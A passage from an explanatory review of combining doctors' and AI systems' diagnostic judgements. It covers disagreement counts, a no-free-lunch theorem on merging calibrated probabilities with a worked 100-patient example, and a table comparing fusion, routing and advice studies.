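- the number of times that siding with the machine against the person was right, minus the number of times it was wrong

For the knee scans, the net loss on shared answers was 10. Siding with the machine gained 25, enough to beat the radiologists' first answers, but siding with the radiologist lost 36, so it did not beat the machine.

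The condition can't predict whether a new system will work, because the counts are available only after people have used it and someone has established the correct answers. It is useful for finding out what went wrong. A hospital with counts like those for the knee scans would know that its doctors were overruling the machine too often or on the wrong cases. If switching to the machine's answer mostly made doctors wrong, the hospital would know that they were following it too often or on the wrong cases.

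Campagner and colleagues interpret the four failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong machine discourages doctors from correcting it. Their own counts don't fit this well, because doctors in those four studies kept their first answer in 68% to 87% of disagreements with the machine. The endoscopists, who did better with the machine than either did alone, kept theirs in only 47%.

Five of the seven studies used simulated AI, meaning the researchers supplied the machine's answers themselves. They therefore also determined which cases it got wrong, and a real machine's mistakes might be easier or harder for doctors to spot. In the two studies with a real machine, doctors and the machine did better together than either did alone, but one of these studies used only 12 spinal X-rays. The colorectal study, with 504 video clips and 21 endoscopists, is much stronger evidence.

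### Why no formula is always safe

If people settle disagreements badly, a formula could do it for them, for example by averaging the two parties' probabilities or following whichever party is more confident. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved that no such formula is safe in every setting, even if both parties are perfectly calibrated.

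The theorem covers yes-or-no questions and fixed rules that use only the two parties' probabilities. Peng and colleagues proved that if such a rule is never less accurate than the *worse* party in any situation, it must follow the same party every time, except when the other is completely certain. Any rule that combines the two in other ways will be less accurate than both in some situations.

Here is such a situation, with 100 patients, a doctor and a machine:

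| Doctor's probability of disease | Machine's probability of disease | Patients | Patients with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 10 | 10 |
| 30% | 60% | 10 | 10 |
| 60% | 60% | 40 | 20 |
| 30% | 30% | 40 | 5 |

The doctor and the machine are both calibrated. The doctor gives 50 patients a 60% chance of disease, and 30 of them have it. The doctor gives the other 50 a 30% chance, and 15 have it. The same is true of the machine. Each diagnoses disease when the probability is above 50%, and each is right about 65 of the 100 patients.

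When the two parties disagree, one puts the probability of disease at 30% and the other at 60%. The average is 45%, so averaging classifies all 20 of those patients as healthy when all 20 are ill. It is right on only 55 patients, 10 fewer than either party alone. Following the more confident party gives the same result, because 30% is further from 50% than 60% is.

Calibration describes each party separately. The machine's estimate is accurate over all the patients it rates at 30%, but not over those among them whom the doctor rates at 60%. The exception is a probability of 0% or 100%, which is always right if the party giving it is calibrated, whatever the other party thinks. Peng and colleagues suggest that one party could therefore make all the decisions while the other overrules only obvious mistakes.

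The theorem shows that calibrated probabilities alone can't guarantee complementarity. Complementarity is still possible, and the theorem doesn't establish how often averaging fails in practice. Peng and colleagues describe two kinds of extra information that can provide a guarantee. The first is that the parties' judgements are independent, as in the classic result that a majority of independent jurors is more accurate than any one of them if each is right more often than not. People and machines that look at the same image rarely make independent judgements.

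The second is data that include both parties' predictions and the correct answer for each case. In the example, records of past patients would show that disagreement is a sign of disease. A rule that diagnosed disease whenever the two disagreed would be right on 75 patients, 10 more than either party alone. The mammography systems of Leibig and of Dvijotham and colleagues used such data to set their thresholds.

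The theorem is therefore compatible with the model by Amin and colleagues. In that model, advice never harms an ideal reader, because that reader already knows how the two parties' information overlaps.

In the language-model study by Xu and colleagues, sending people the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident mostly gave them questions that they got wrong too. The model's confidence averaged 52% on questions that both got wrong, 65% on those that only the people got right, and 77% to 81% on those the model got right. The subject of a question may be a better guide to when people can correct the model. Shi and colleagues found that people corrected the model relatively often on questions about deceptive AI systems, while the model was more often the only one right on questions about bias and fairness. They caution that these differences may be specific to their datasets.

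### The cases side by side

The table below compares the main cases. Five of them used only fusion, and in all five the combination beat both the people and the machine, even though the machine alone was better than the people in four. When people instead received the machine's output as advice, the combination clearly beat both only with LYNA's outlines on lymph-node slides. The meta-analysis's finding that combinations fail when the machine is better may therefore apply mainly to advice.

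Studies that merged human and machine predictions often used several people's judgements, and researchers did the merging after they had collected those judgements. So nobody has shown that the gains from merging would hold in a working clinic.

MASAI, PRAIM and the Nairobi study have the opposite weakness, since they took place in everyday care but didn't test the machine alone.

| Case | How the judgements were combined | Better alone | All three measured? | Gain |
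|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdSynth, galaxies | Fusion and routing | Unknown, as the crowd set the reference standard | No | Labour |
| Galaxy Zoo Express | Routing | Unknown, for the same reason | No | Labour |
| Mechanical Turk workers and GPT-4 | Fusion | Machine, slightly | Yes | Accuracy, beat both |
| Lay raters and Sonnet | Routing | Machine, slightly | Yes | None |
| Lymph-node slides, 2016 contest entry | Fusion | Pathologist | Yes | Accuracy (AUC), beat both |
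| Lymph-node slides, LYNA | Advice | Unclear | Yes | Accuracy and labour, beat both |
| Skin lesions, single raters | Advice | Machine | Yes | Accuracy, but no better than the machine |
| Skin lesions, groups of raters | Fusion | Machine | Yes | Accuracy, beat both |
| Suspicious moles in clinics | Advice | Machine | Yes | Accuracy over the dermatologists; more melanomas found than by the machine, but more false alarms |
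| Chest X-rays, predictions shown to radiologists | Advice | Machine | Yes | None on average |
| Chest X-rays, merged by formula | Fusion | Machine | Yes | Accuracy (AUC), beat both |
| German mammograms, simulation | Routing | Radiologist | Yes | Accuracy and labour, beat both |
| MASAI, Swedish mammography trial | Routing and advice | Unknown | No | Accuracy and labour, compared with two radiologists |
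| PRAIM, German mammography study | Advice | Unknown | No | Accuracy, compared with two radiologists |
| Physicians with GPT-4, diagnosis trial | Advice | Machine | Yes | None detected |
| Rheumatology cases, ALLIANCE trial | Advice | About equal | Yes | Labour |
| Physicians' and language models' lists of diagnoses | Fusion | Machine | Yes | Accuracy, beat both |
| Nairobi clinics, AI Consult | Advice | Unknown | No | Accuracy, compared with clinicians alone |
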